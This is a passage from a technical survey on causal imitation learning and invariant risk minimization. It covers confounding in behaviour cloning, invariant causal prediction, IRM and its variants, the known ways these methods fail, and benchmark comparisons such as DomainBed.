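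The method depends on this separation of aspects, known as disentanglement. To test it, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the MountainCar inputs, so that each number combined all the original ones. The score fell from −137 to −145 with the reward search and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A mask also keeps or removes each input entirely, so it can't help with the inertia problem, where the policy needs the same speed reading that causes the problem.

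### Reweighting the data and choosing the starting point

Spencer and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. The current policy runs in the simulator, and the method estimates how much more often the policy visits each recorded situation than the expert did. The next round of training weights each situation by that ratio. In the driving example with q = 0.1, conflicts between the road and the last action make up 2% of the recordings but 20% of the situations the clone encounters. Each conflict would therefore get a weight of 10, and a policy that always repeats its last action would have a weighted error of 20% instead of 2%.

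If ε is the weighted error and γ the error in the estimated ratios, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), so it no longer grows with the square of T. But the method can't reweight a situation that the expert never visited. Spencer and colleagues expect many real problems to fall between the easy case, where plain cloning suffices, and the case where only new labels help. They report no test of the reweighting, because plain cloning left no room for improvement on the standard benchmarks.

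Another approach is to control how each demonstration begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, tested it on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. They added a coloured square to the image to show the last force applied, and drew the starting state at random. At the first step the expert has not yet acted, so the square's colour is unrelated to the pole's angle. Later in the run, both depend on the same past, so comparing them is no longer informative.

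Pfrommer and colleagues' method checks each input at the first step. It keeps the input if some underlying quantity, such as the angle, is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions over the next few steps, and masks it otherwise. They prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never removes an input that the expert uses. It may keep some that the expert ignores.

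On CartPole, the masked policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, a gap remained between the two policies, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to imperfect disentanglement. The method requires no rewards and no questions to the expert, but it does require the ability to start the system in any state and measure the underlying quantities, which is easier in a simulator than on a road.

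### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

The search over masks, the reweighting and the choice of starting states all rely on the learner's input containing the information the expert acted on. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) examine what happens when some of that information is missing. Their example is drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not the tail lights that drivers react to.

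They reduce the problem to a few variables with two values each. Let Z be the visible traffic situation and L the tail light of the car in front, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. The driver takes action 1 when Z and L match and action 0 otherwise, which is always the right choice and earns a reward of 1. The drone footage doesn't show L, so the driver seems to choose at random, taking each action half the time whatever Z is. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly is right only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. More footage would not help, because the error comes from the missing L.

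Zhang and colleagues also prove exactly when the causal graph guarantees that imitation can match the expert's reward. Some set of visible inputs must block every path between action and reward other than the action's own effects. In the drone example, the tail light opens a path that nothing visible can block:

action ← tail light → reward.

If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect the reward, copying the driver's behaviour for each value of Z would be enough. Missing information is therefore harmful only if the outcome depends on it. According to the theory, cloning also works when the learner sees everything the expert used, which Spencer and colleagues cite in support of their position.

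*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions and uses it to select the inputs for each one. In one example, the learner should copy the first action at its overall frequency, ignoring all inputs, and copy the second based on a single input.

A learner can also mislead itself about what it can't see. Ortega and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem, which they call delusion, in *Shaking the Foundations*. Suppose that one of two doors is unlocked, each with equal probability, and that the expert knows which but picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The unlocked door sticks on 20% of attempts, and the locked one never opens. In the recordings, an expert who tries door A and fails is still more likely than not to have picked the unlocked door:

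0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64.

Such an expert tries A again 61% of the time, and a perfect clone does the same. But the clone made its first choice without knowing anything, so that choice is no evidence about the doors. If it treated its own action as an intervention and learned only from the result, the probability that A is unlocked would be

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17,

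and it would try A again only 23% of the time. Every combination of choice and result occurs in these recordings, so full support doesn't prevent the error. According to Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, the usual way to learn the correct response is to let the learner act while it has access to an expert, a simulator or both.

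### Confounding noise and instruments

Sometimes the hidden influence is noise that the expert doesn't see either. Suppose that a drone pilot answers every offset s with a correction of −s, and that a gust u adds to both the offset and the recorded control:

s = z + u
a = −s + u.

Here z is the part of the offset that follows from the drone's position some time earlier. If z and u are independent and have equal variance, an ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of −0.5, so the clone corrects only half of each offset. An instrumental variable solves this problem. It must predict the input, be unrelated to the noise, and affect the action only through the input. The earlier position meets these conditions. When z rises by one, s rises by one and a falls by one, which gives the pilot's true slope of −1.

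Swamy and colleagues applied this idea to imitation in 2022. In their setting, as Shao and colleagues describe it, the noise in one action carries over into the next, but older states are free of it and can serve as instruments. Shao and colleagues also allow for information that only the expert has. Their method learns to predict how a run will continue from its history up to k steps ago, where k is the time after which the noise no longer matters, and then trains the policy on these predictions. The older history serves as the instrument and also contains clues about what the expert knew.

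One of their tests concerns airline prices. The simulated experts know the seasonal demand, which the data omit, but not the fluctuating costs that disturb the prices. Plain cloning did little better than a random policy, and giving the clone the full history hardly helped. An adapted version of Swamy and colleagues' method removed much of the effect of the cost fluctuations but could not account for the season. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage almost disappeared at k = 20, because a history that old contains little information about the present season.

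The approach assumes that the noise adds to the action and that k, or an upper bound on it, is known. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't confirm the value of k. Their bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert still grows with T², as is usual for methods that can't consult the expert during training.

### Causal adjustment on long tasks

The most recent work combines the choice of inputs with better protection against accumulating errors. In March 2026, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested simulated robots navigating mazes. In one task, the expert controlling a four-legged "ant" knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on the robot's direction and a hidden wind. The compass helps predict the expert's turns as long as the wind behaves as it did in the demonstrations,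 but the researchers changed the wind for the final test. A humanoid robot faced a similar problem, with tremors in place of wind.

The causal methods use the known causal graph to leave out the misleading sensor. Two of them, both new, also train the policy in the simulator, using a reward derived from the demonstrations. The table gives the share of successful runs in the final test.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning with selected inputs | Better of the two new methods |
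|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Cloning succeeded in the ant mazes only with selected inputs. But even with the right inputs, the clone's success rate fell from 89% of the expert's in the medium ant maze to 71% in the large one and 31% in the medium humanoid maze. Tagor and colleagues attribute this decline to small errors that accumulate over longer runs, as the error bounds suggest. A correct causal graph therefore doesn't protect a clone from covariate shift. Results from the large humanoid maze are little evidence either way, since even the expert rarely succeeded there.

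For the methods that practise in the simulator, versions with and without the misleading sensor earned similar rewards during training, and their rewards differed only after the hidden conditions changed. Testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem, even though the policies were choosing their own actions. The causal methods avoided it because the researchers had supplied the graph, which showed that the compass was unreliable.

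## How can invariance across data environments separate causes from correlates?

Unlike in the maze experiments, nobody can confidently draw the causal graph for most data. But data often come from several environments, such as different places, periods or experimental conditions, and comparing them can help identify causes. A link that stays the same in every environment is a better candidate for a cause than one that varies. For example, drivers brake for pedestrians in every town, but a brake light is a less reliable sign of braking in cars with faulty bulbs.

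### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every data environment, with random noise of the same distribution. Anything else may change as long as the changes do not act on the target itself, and the researcher need not know what changed. The basic version also assumes that the target and the inputs have no hidden common causes.

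The procedure fits a regression on each subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across data environments. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose recordings come from a city fleet with working brake lights and a village fleet whose lights often fail, and drivers brake only for pedestrians. The empty subset predicts the same rate of braking everywhere, so it fails because city drivers brake more. The light alone fails because it is a weaker sign of braking in the village. The pedestrian alone passes, and so does the pair of pedestrian and light, since the light gets no weight when the pedestrian is also an input. The procedure selects the pedestrian because it is the only input in both passing subsets.

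Let α be the chance that a test wrongly rejects a subset, say 5%. The true set of causes is one of the subsets, so it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside it, so the selected inputs are all real causes with probability at least 1 − α. Testing many subsets doesn't weaken this guarantee, which depends only on the test of the true set.

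The procedure may not find all the causes. If both fleets met equally many pedestrians, they would brake equally often, the empty subset would pass, and the procedure would identify no causes. It also identifies none when there is only one data environment. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, the procedure can identify every cause if someone has fixed each input in turn at a value other than its usual mean, though sometimes a single well-chosen intervention is enough.

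The number of subsets doubles with every added input. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and about 10²³⁶ subsets. A researcher can limit the number of causes or screen the inputs first, but no shortcut is likely to work in every case. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler problem with two data environments, linear relationships and exact knowledge of all the covariances. They proved that even deciding whether any non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

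Images and text pose a further difficulty, because single pixels and letters are rarely causes of anything. A picture is recognizable as a cow because of the animal's shape, which is spread over many pixels. A method for such data has to construct the causal features as well as select them.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that does both. They introduced it with a small example:

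X₁ := noise with variance v
Y := X₁ + noise with variance v
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, and its effect, X₂. The data come from two environments, one with v = 10 and one with v = 20.

A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. When X₂ is also available, it helps to predict the part of Y that X₁ leaves open, which is Y's own noise. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise plus a disturbance of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise is v/(v + 1) times the difference. The full prediction is

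X₁ + v/(v + 1) × (X₂ − X₁).

| Inputs used | Weights for v = 10 | Weights for v = 20 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Both | 1/11 on X₁, 10/11 on X₂ | 1/21 on X₁, 20/21 on X₂ | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Using X₂ cuts the error by a factor of 11 in the first data environment and 21 in the second. Ordinary training on pooled data with equal numbers of examples from each environment behaves as if v were 15, so it puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂.

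Suppose someone sets X₂ to one million. Y does not change, because X₂ does not influence it. The regression fitted to both inputs in the first data environment predicts about 909,000, an error of about the same size. The regression on X₁ is as accurate as before.

The regression on X₁ alone is the only one whose weight doesn't change between data environments, but invariant causal prediction would still miss it. The regression's errors have variance 10 in one data environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects the subset {X₁}, along with every other subset.

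### Risk in the worst data environment

Let Rₑ(f) be the risk of a predictor f in data environment e, meaning its average loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor whose worst-case risk is low:

worst-case risk of f = the largest Rₑ(f) over all data environments e.

"All" includes data environments that nobody has observed, because it covers every intervention on the inputs, such as do(X₂ = 1,000,000). The noise in Y may also vary within a fixed range, but the expected value of Y given its causes must stay the same. X₂ can take any value, so a predictor that gives it any fixed non-zero weight has infinite worst-case risk. In general, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk uses only the direct causes of Y.

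In practice, a learner has only the training data environments. It could minimise the risk in the worst of those, but in the example this makes matters worse. A predictor that starts from X₁ and gives X₂ − X₁ a weight of b has a mean squared error of

(1 − b)² × v + b².

For any b other than 1, the error is larger when v = 20, so the second data environment is the worst. Minimising the error there gives b = 20/21, which puts more weight on X₂ than ordinary training does.

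Subtracting a baseline from each risk keeps noisy data environments from dominating, but it does not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, the resulting predictor still satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training risks. In the example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. Minimising the worst training risk protects against new mixtures of the training data environments, but not against conditions outside their range.

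Another common approach, from domain adaptation, is to transform the inputs until they have the same distribution in every data environment. That would count against X₁, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, even though the rule from X₁ to Y is the same in both.

### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a final rule w turns the features into a prediction. The combined predictor is w ∘ Φ, which means applying Φ first and then w. IRM then solves a constrained problem:

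minimise the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over the training data environments e,
subject to: for each e, no other final rule on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The constraint requires that refitting the final rule on any single data environment, with Φ held fixed, would not reduce the error there. Accuracy can still differ between data environments. In the example, a representation that outputs X₁ satisfies the constraint with w = 1. One that outputs X₂ does not, because the best weight is 0.952 in one data environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that always outputs zero also satisfies the constraint, but its error is too high for it to be the minimiser.

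*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the constraint in terms of information. For classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and free to apply any final rule to the features Φ(X), the constraint means that the label Y is independent of the data environment given Φ(X). Once we know an example's features, we learn nothing more about its label from knowing which environment it came from.

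The result depends on the target. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label images, the image causes the label, so the link between them is often stable and ordinary training has a good chance of success. A stable link to the label is not enough for a reward model, because if raters in every data environment favour long answers equally, an invariant predictor of their labels will still use length.

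### The practical penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking a single Φ means finding the best final rule in every data environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with an approximation called IRMv1, in which Φ produces the whole prediction and w is just a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

minimise the sum over e of Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

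The first term is the ordinary training loss. The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk in data environment e. If it would, the final rule w = 1 is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the summed risks.

Comparing the best final rules directly is misleading close to the solution, because the difference between them jumps there, unlike the slope. If a representation shrinks X₂ by a factor of 1,000, the best final rule multiplies it by 1,000 to compensate, so the final rules look further apart the closer the representation comes to dropping X₂.

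In the two-variable example, the pooled regression has a slope of +0.59 when v = 10 and −0.59 when v = 20. Its predictions are slightly too large for the first data environment and slightly too small for the second. Ordinary training doesn't correct this because the two slopes cancel when added, but squaring them before adding them prevents the cancellation.

The same example shows why two data environments can be enough. Any linear predictor has the form a × X₁ + b × (X₂ − X₁), and with squared error its slope is

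2 × [v × (a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)) + b²].

This is zero for both v = 10 and v = 20 only if b² and the expression multiplied by v are both zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 1, which gives the causal predictor, or 0, which gives a predictor that always predicts zero. The causal predictor has the lower risk.

With a finite λ, the penalty only discourages using X₂. At λ = 10,000, the predictor that minimises the IRMv1 objective still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.12, which would produce an error of over 100,000 if someone set X₂ to one million. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a version of this example weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the training loss.

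### How many data environments the theory requires

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a theorem about when invariance across the training data environments extends to all others. The theorem assumes that Y is a linear function of some hidden causal features plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those features. The learner sees d inputs, which are linear mixtures of the causal features and other features that may be correlated with the noise in any way. The theorem also assumes that the causal features can be recovered from these mixtures.

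Let Φ be a linear representation that retains r independent combinations of the inputs. If some final rule on top of Φ is the best linear one in every training data environment, it is also the best in every other one, provided that there are more than

d − r + d/r

training data environments and that they differ in sufficiently varied ways. The second requirement, called linear general position, excludes data environments that merely repeat one another's information. Almost any collection of sufficient size satisfies it.

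For d = 20 inputs, the formula requires more than 12 data environments if r = 10 and more than 39 if r = 1. For 1,000 inputs and r = 1, it requires more than 1,999. A representation that keeps more of the input (a higher r) needs fewer. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and in the two-variable example it requires more than two data environments although two suffice. In simulations with 20 inputs, they used only three, and IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the real causes. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations, the kind neural networks learn.

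### Coloured digits

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, tested a nonlinear case using a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and each label is then flipped with probability 0.25, so a rule that classifies every shape correctly is right 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green according to its final label, but a second random flip reverses the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training data environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

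A rule based only on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Colour corresponds to X₂ because the label influences it, and the strength of that influence varies across environments.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues later recreated the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) and added a network trained to minimise the worst training risk. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

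| Training method | Arjovsky and colleagues: training | Arjovsky and colleagues: test | Ahuja and colleagues: training | Ahuja and colleagues: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 | 84.9 | 10.5 |
| Lowest worst training risk | – | – | 84.3 | 15.2 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

IRMv1 came within about six points of the colour-blind network in the first study and nine in the second, without any instruction to ignore colour. Minimising the worst training risk hardly helped, because even in the training data environment where colour is less reliable, it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

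The second study also found IRMv1 unstable, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points in test accuracy over ten runs. Ahuja and colleagues proposed an alternative that gives each data environment its own final rule and averages the rules to make predictions. Training adjusts the rules in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the invariant predictors are exactly the points at which changing any one environment's rule would not lower that environment's risk. One version of the method reached 59.9% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

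IRMv1 gained 49.8 points in the test of Arjovsky and colleagues but lost 16.6 points in training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far conditions will change. For a fixed classifier, accuracy varies in a straight line with the probability that the colour is flipped. A line through the training and test scores of each method puts the crossing point at a probability of about 0.34. Below that, ordinary training would be more accurate, and a flip probability of 0.34 is already well outside the training range of 0.1 to 0.2. (The estimate is rough because the training scores may include some memorised examples.)

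Gu and colleagues make the same point using a classifier that tells cows from camels. Ignoring the background is safest if cows may turn up anywhere, but it discards useful information if most of them will still be standing on grass. Their method penalises each input according to how much the predictions vary across data environments when that input is included. Adjusting a single setting moves the result gradually from the most predictive model to the causal one.

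### Shortcuts in text

In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues applied IRMv1 to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained a linear classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed. The tasks were to predict whether a book review was helpful, what a news article was about, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance.

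The experiments used three versions of a shortcut for each task. In the first, the label determined which marker word was inserted into the text. In the second, a hidden confounder influenced both the label and the marker. In the third, examples were selected so that an existing feature of the text correlated with the label. Each shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed in the test data.

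In all nine tests, IRMv1 did better than ordinary training on data that differed from the training data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but worse on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. For book reviews with markers chosen by label, ordinary training fell from 81.4% to 11.7% when the shortcut reversed, while IRMv1 fell from 75.8% to 67.2%. IRMv1's success with a confounder is relevant to the earlier example of long answers, but here the confounder had the same effect on the label in every data environment, and only its link to the marker varied.

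Grunenwald and colleagues then reduced the difference between the two data environments. A small difference was often enough, but IRMv1 became equivalent to ordinary training when there was none. The method can identify a shortcut only through differences between environments, so it cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation that is equally strong in all the training data.

They also tested a shortcut based on names for which the language model already had learned associations. They inserted Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. After ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points on average. With λ = 10, the drop was 14.6 points, and overall test accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. With the stronger penalty of λ = 100, the drop was only 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%, and accuracy on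 reviews with no inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which correlation to remove and built the data environments so that it varied. With ordinary data, someone has to decide how to divide the examples into environments. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the examples are divided by something the target does not influence, such as an earlier event. Dividing them by the target or one of its effects can destroy the relationship the method is meant to find. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, considers the choice of environments a central obstacle and says there is limited evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training.

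## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Colored MNIST has one obvious spurious feature, and its strength differs between the two training environments. Photographs and ordinary text may contain hundreds of spurious features, and nobody knows in advance which ones vary between environments. Since 2020, researchers have worked out conditions under which IRM misses the causal features, and have tested whether models trained with IRM predict better on data from new sources than models trained the ordinary way.

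### Too few data environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with a label y that is either +1 or −1. The causal features have the same relationship to the label in every data environment. Each spurious feature equals y times a strength that differs between environments, plus normally distributed noise. The learner receives only a mixture of these features, but it has unlimited data, so small samples can't explain a failure.

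Suppose two spurious features both have noise of variance 1, and their strengths are 3 and 1 in one data environment and 1 and 3 in the other. IRM's constraint rules out each feature by itself, because the best final rule for that feature differs between environments. But the sum of the features has a strength of 4 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the same final rule is best in both and the constraint accepts the sum.

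If we add a causal feature with a strength of 1 and noise of variance 1, and both labels are equally common, the causal feature alone gives the right label 84% of the time and the sum alone 99.8%. IRM picks the predictor with the lowest training risk among those that satisfy its constraint, so it relies on the sum. If both spurious links reverse after training, the sum alone is right 0.2% of the time.

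A third data environment where both strengths are 1 would expose the sum, whose strength there is only 2. No other combination of the two features looks stable in all three. In general, each data environment after the first eliminates one independent combination, so with d spurious dimensions and E data environments,

d + 1 − E

combinations survive. With 10 spurious dimensions and three data environments, 8 survive, and it takes 11 data environments to eliminate them all.

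Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact for linear predictors in their model. If E is greater than d, then under mild conditions every useful predictor that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features. If E is at most d and the strengths in different data environments are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best predictor that uses only causal features. As in the example, even a predictor that uses only spurious features can make fewer training errors than the causal one.

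Fewer data environments are needed if the spurious features vary together. If a hundred background details always become stronger or weaker in fixed proportion, two environments can be enough, because only one direction has to be eliminated. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes this qualification in general terms. It also proves that if the spurious links are identical in all environments, no sample size is large enough to identify the invariant features.

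### Far from the training data

For nonlinear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues found no number of data environments that guarantees success. They construct a predictor that uses only the causal features on inputs close to the training data, but uses all the features on other inputs, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

With 100 spurious dimensions, noise of variance 1 and three training environments, the constructed predictor can, by the paper's formulas, agree with the causal one on all but about 4 in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In a new environment that differs from the training ones by about 3.4 standard deviations in every spurious dimension, the constructed predictor behaves like one from ordinary training on about 97% of examples. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets more than 94% of examples wrong.

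The proof shows that the IRM penalty can't exclude such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would produce one. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is safe only if the training environments roughly cover the conditions the predictor later faces, and in that case they expect ordinary training to do just as well. On this view, a nonlinear invariant predictor depends on how well its training data cover later conditions, much as a cloned policy does.

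### What the practical penalty misses

IRMv1, the practical approximation, can fail with a single spurious feature and any number of data environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows this with an example in which the label and two inputs are all +1 or −1. The causal input X₁ differs from the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The spurious input X₂ differs from the label at a rate that depends on the environment. Suppose this rate is 20% in one training environment, 30% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

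| Method | Prediction | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.714 × X₁ + 0.214 × X₂ | 0.161 | 0.280 |
| IRMv1, with zero penalty | 0.625 × X₁ + 0.331 × X₂ | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 × X₁ | 0.180 | 0.180 |

IRMv1 gives X₂ more weight than ordinary training does. Its prediction is 0.956 when both inputs are +1, which is slightly too high in both training environments, and 0.294 when only X₁ is +1, which is too low in both. These errors cancel, so multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the loss. IRMv1 tests only for such a factor, so this predictor passes. Full IRM also allows the two values to be corrected separately, and the predictor fails that test because the best corrections differ between the environments. More environments wouldn't help IRMv1, because a predictor that passes its test at two different rates for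 X₂ passes at every rate.

IRMv1 can also produce a useless predictor. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1, trained with a standard penalty method on each of two versions of the coloured digits, ended with a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing. That is −ln 0.5, the loss of a predictor that gives each label a probability of 50% whatever the input. On one version, another optimisation procedure avoided this and reached a test loss of 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for the predictor used as the ideal.

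### What the successors change

The same paper proposes a fix that requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every data environment, whereas IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same. In the example with two binary inputs, the new condition rules out any weight on X₂, because the average of X₂ for a given label changes with the environment. The new method's test loss on that version of the digits was 0.29.

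Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation in 2020 as a way to make a model's risks equal across data environments. Its simpler form, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of those risks. The other form minimises the worst risk over mixtures of the environments, where some weights can be negative. If two environments have risks of 10 and 12, weights of −1 and 2 produce an imagined environment with a risk of 14, as if conditions had moved further in the direction that raised the risk from 10 to 12.

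V-REx pushes risks to be equal across environments, which is the wrong goal when the target is noisier in some environments than in others. In the two-variable regression used to introduce IRM, the causal predictor has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while predicting that Y equals its effect, X₂, gives an error of 1 in both. With a strong penalty, V-REx would therefore choose X₂, the spurious feature. V-REx suits Colored MNIST better because the labels there are equally noisy in every environment.

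Minimising the worst training risk, which barely helped on Colored MNIST, is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The groups can be whole data environments or smaller subsets, such as photographs of cows on beaches. If a classifier errs on 1% of cows on grass and 60% of cows on beaches, and beaches make up 5% of the photographs, the average error is only 4%, but group DRO tries to reduce the 60% error. With small groups, the risk estimates are noisy and the method can overfit, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning.

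Information-bottleneck variants add a penalty on how much information the representation carries. They help when the spurious features only repeat information in the causal ones, because the representation with the lowest penalty then leaves the spurious features out. They would not help in the example with two spurious features whose sum looks stable, because the sum is a single number and predicts the label better than the causal feature does.

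Other methods try to infer the data environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) builds on one such method, ZIN. ZIN uses additional information about each example to search for the division of the data that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible, and trains the predictor to lower the penalty under that division. Wang, Lai and Zhong add a second network that sets the weight of the penalty, and report better results than with a fixed weight in most of their tests.

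IRMv1 can also fail with large networks, because they can fit the training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared slope that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ in every data environment, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. When predictions are already nearly perfect, rescaling them can't improve them much, so the penalty is close to zero even if the network relies on a shortcut.

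Their remedy applies the idea of risk extrapolation to the penalty. They square the slope for each example before averaging, and then either penalise the worst mixture, again allowing negative weights, or add the variance across data environments. This did better than earlier variants of IRM in their tests, which include four image datasets. With noisy labels, however, the new penalty stays above zero even for the causal predictor, because the loss on single examples would still fall if the predictions were larger or smaller.

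### DomainBed

Most of these methods did well in their inventors' experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop IRM, compared 14 methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits, and five collections of real images. For each dataset, they trained on all environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

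Researchers must also choose those settings, such as the weight of the IRM penalty. The usual rule is to take the network that does best on held-out examples from the training environments, but this favours shortcuts that work there. A second rule holds out one training environment at a time for validation. A third uses data from the test environment, which would not be available in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this rule only as a reference point.

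The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent. The CORAL method matches the averages and correlations of the features across data environments.

| Method | Chosen on held-out training examples | Chosen on a left-out data environment | Chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
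| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL was an exception in their own results, with a lead of 1.8 points under the second rule, but they found no statistically significant improvement from any method. Using a network with 50 layers instead of 18 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points.

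On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how the settings were chosen. With the settings that worked best on test data, IRM scored 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. With settings chosen on held-out training examples, the scores were 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM could therefore find a better predictor, but ordinary validation did not identify it. The same problem arose with cloned policies, where the policy that copied its last action had the lower validation loss.

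### Large pretrained models

Plain training has since become an even stronger competitor. *ERM++*, a 2023 recipe for tuning it more carefully, improved accuracy by over 5% on five datasets and beat the best specialised methods of the time. Pretraining made a larger difference. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The classifier averaged 98.59% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 85.5% for plain training in DomainBed. Giving the classifier the style of each image as an extra input did not change the average.

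Scores this high leave little room for any method to show an advantage. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the standard benchmarks are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar images were in the pretraining data. A model may therefore classify cartoons accurately because it has already seen many of them rather than because it has learned to ignore style.

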